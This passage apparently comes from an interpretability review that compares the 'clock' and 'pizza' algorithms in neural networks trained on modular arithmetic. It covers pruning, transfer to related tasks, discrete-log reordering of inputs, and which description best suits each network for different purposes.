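| Tolerance, neurons with the largest output weights first | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The networks in the two columns have the same label but behave very differently. Much of the difference in learning subtraction comes from spare capacity. In one experiment, when the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated networks before teaching them subtraction, learning it took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. For someone who wants to prune or retrain a network, the number of working neurons is more useful to know than the name of the algorithm.

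The algorithm still matters for some changes to the task. When the new task was to give (a + b + 7) mod p, or a fixed reshuffling of the usual answers, both groups learned 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than new networks, and neither had a consistent advantage. Such tasks need only a new last step, so a network can keep its existing way of adding.

The results for multiplication qualify the success of the discrete-log account. Practice in one operation slowed the networks down on the other, even though addition and multiplication use the same algorithm in that account. This is probably because multiplication requires the numbers in a different order around each circle, so the network has to undo its old arrangement. The shared catalog entry helps a person understand both networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can reuse its parts.

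### Networks that fit no entry

A catalog that describes two algorithms well may still be a poor guide if most networks match neither. This may be true of modular addition, since most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circular embeddings.

Some of those networks may use circles after all, as McCracken and colleagues found for one network with looping embeddings. The multiplication networks looked just as unfamiliar until someone put the numbers in the right order. It makes sense to try different coordinates before adding a network to the "other" row.

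A researcher with enough freedom to reorder inputs and choose directions can make many networks resemble an entry in the catalog. Reordering inputs by their discrete logarithm is convincing because mathematics fixes the order in advance, except for the choice of base, and changing the base only relabels the frequencies. If a researcher instead searched for the order that gave the best-looking circle, they would need to check that order on new networks.

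### Three networks and several purposes

The test results differ between networks, and sometimes between stages of the same network's computation. Model A is easy to classify. Its neurons, its isolated logits and the errors it makes when damaged all match the pizza algorithm, so the "pizza" label is a good idealization at every stage.

Yip and colleagues' main network is a pizza at the neurons and nearly a clock at the logits. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its pattern of logits, so by their definition this network is a clock, whereas Yip and colleagues call it a pizza because of its circuit. This disagreement is about the catalog, and specifying which stage each entry describes could settle it. Eberle and colleagues propose listing operations separately from the mechanisms that implement them, which would have this effect.

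Side-by-side MLPs fit the catalog's current entries worst. In the ones that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, the first layer forms a torus, which matches neither entry, and the word "clock" describes only the logits.

A researcher could distinguish such a network from a true clock by deleting neurons according to their phases. Suppose the phase differences are spread evenly around the circle, and the researcher removes the half of the neurons whose differences are closest to 180°. By the formula for partly correlated phases, the correct logit for opposite inputs should fall to about 40% of its value for identical inputs. In an ideal clock, where the neurons receive only the summed angle, no choice of deletions would produce this pattern. *Grokking Can Be Steered* deleted neurons at random, by size, or by their effect on accuracy, so its deletions do not test this.

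The most useful description of each network depends on what someone wants to do with it:

| Purpose | Model A | Yip and colleagues' main network | Side-by-side MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the logits | Pizza | Clock | Clock |
| Explain the first layer | Pizza | Pizza with a correction | Neither entry |
| Predict which sums suffer when a part is removed | Pizza | Pizza with a correction | Phase differences |
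| Predict how fast it learns a related task | Not tested | Not tested | Number of working neurons |
| Tell a general rule from memorized answers | Any entry | Any entry | Any entry |

For the side-by-side MLP, the rows about the first layer and about learning speed come from different sets of networks, because no study has measured both in the same network. The row about removing parts is a prediction for both that architecture and Yip and colleagues' network. It has some support in Yip and colleagues' network, where removing the linear half of ReLU returns the logits to the pizza formula.

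Clock and pizza work best as idealizations when the same label fits a network from its first layer to its logits and the question is about the distance between the inputs. They also work as coordinates for the logits of a wider range of networks, provided that researchers check how far those logits lie from the clock–pizza line. The labels misdescribe a network when a researcher assigns them based on its logits and then uses them to describe its neurons. The abstract algorithm is the safest choice for statements about all these networks, but the least useful for predicting how a particular one will fail.
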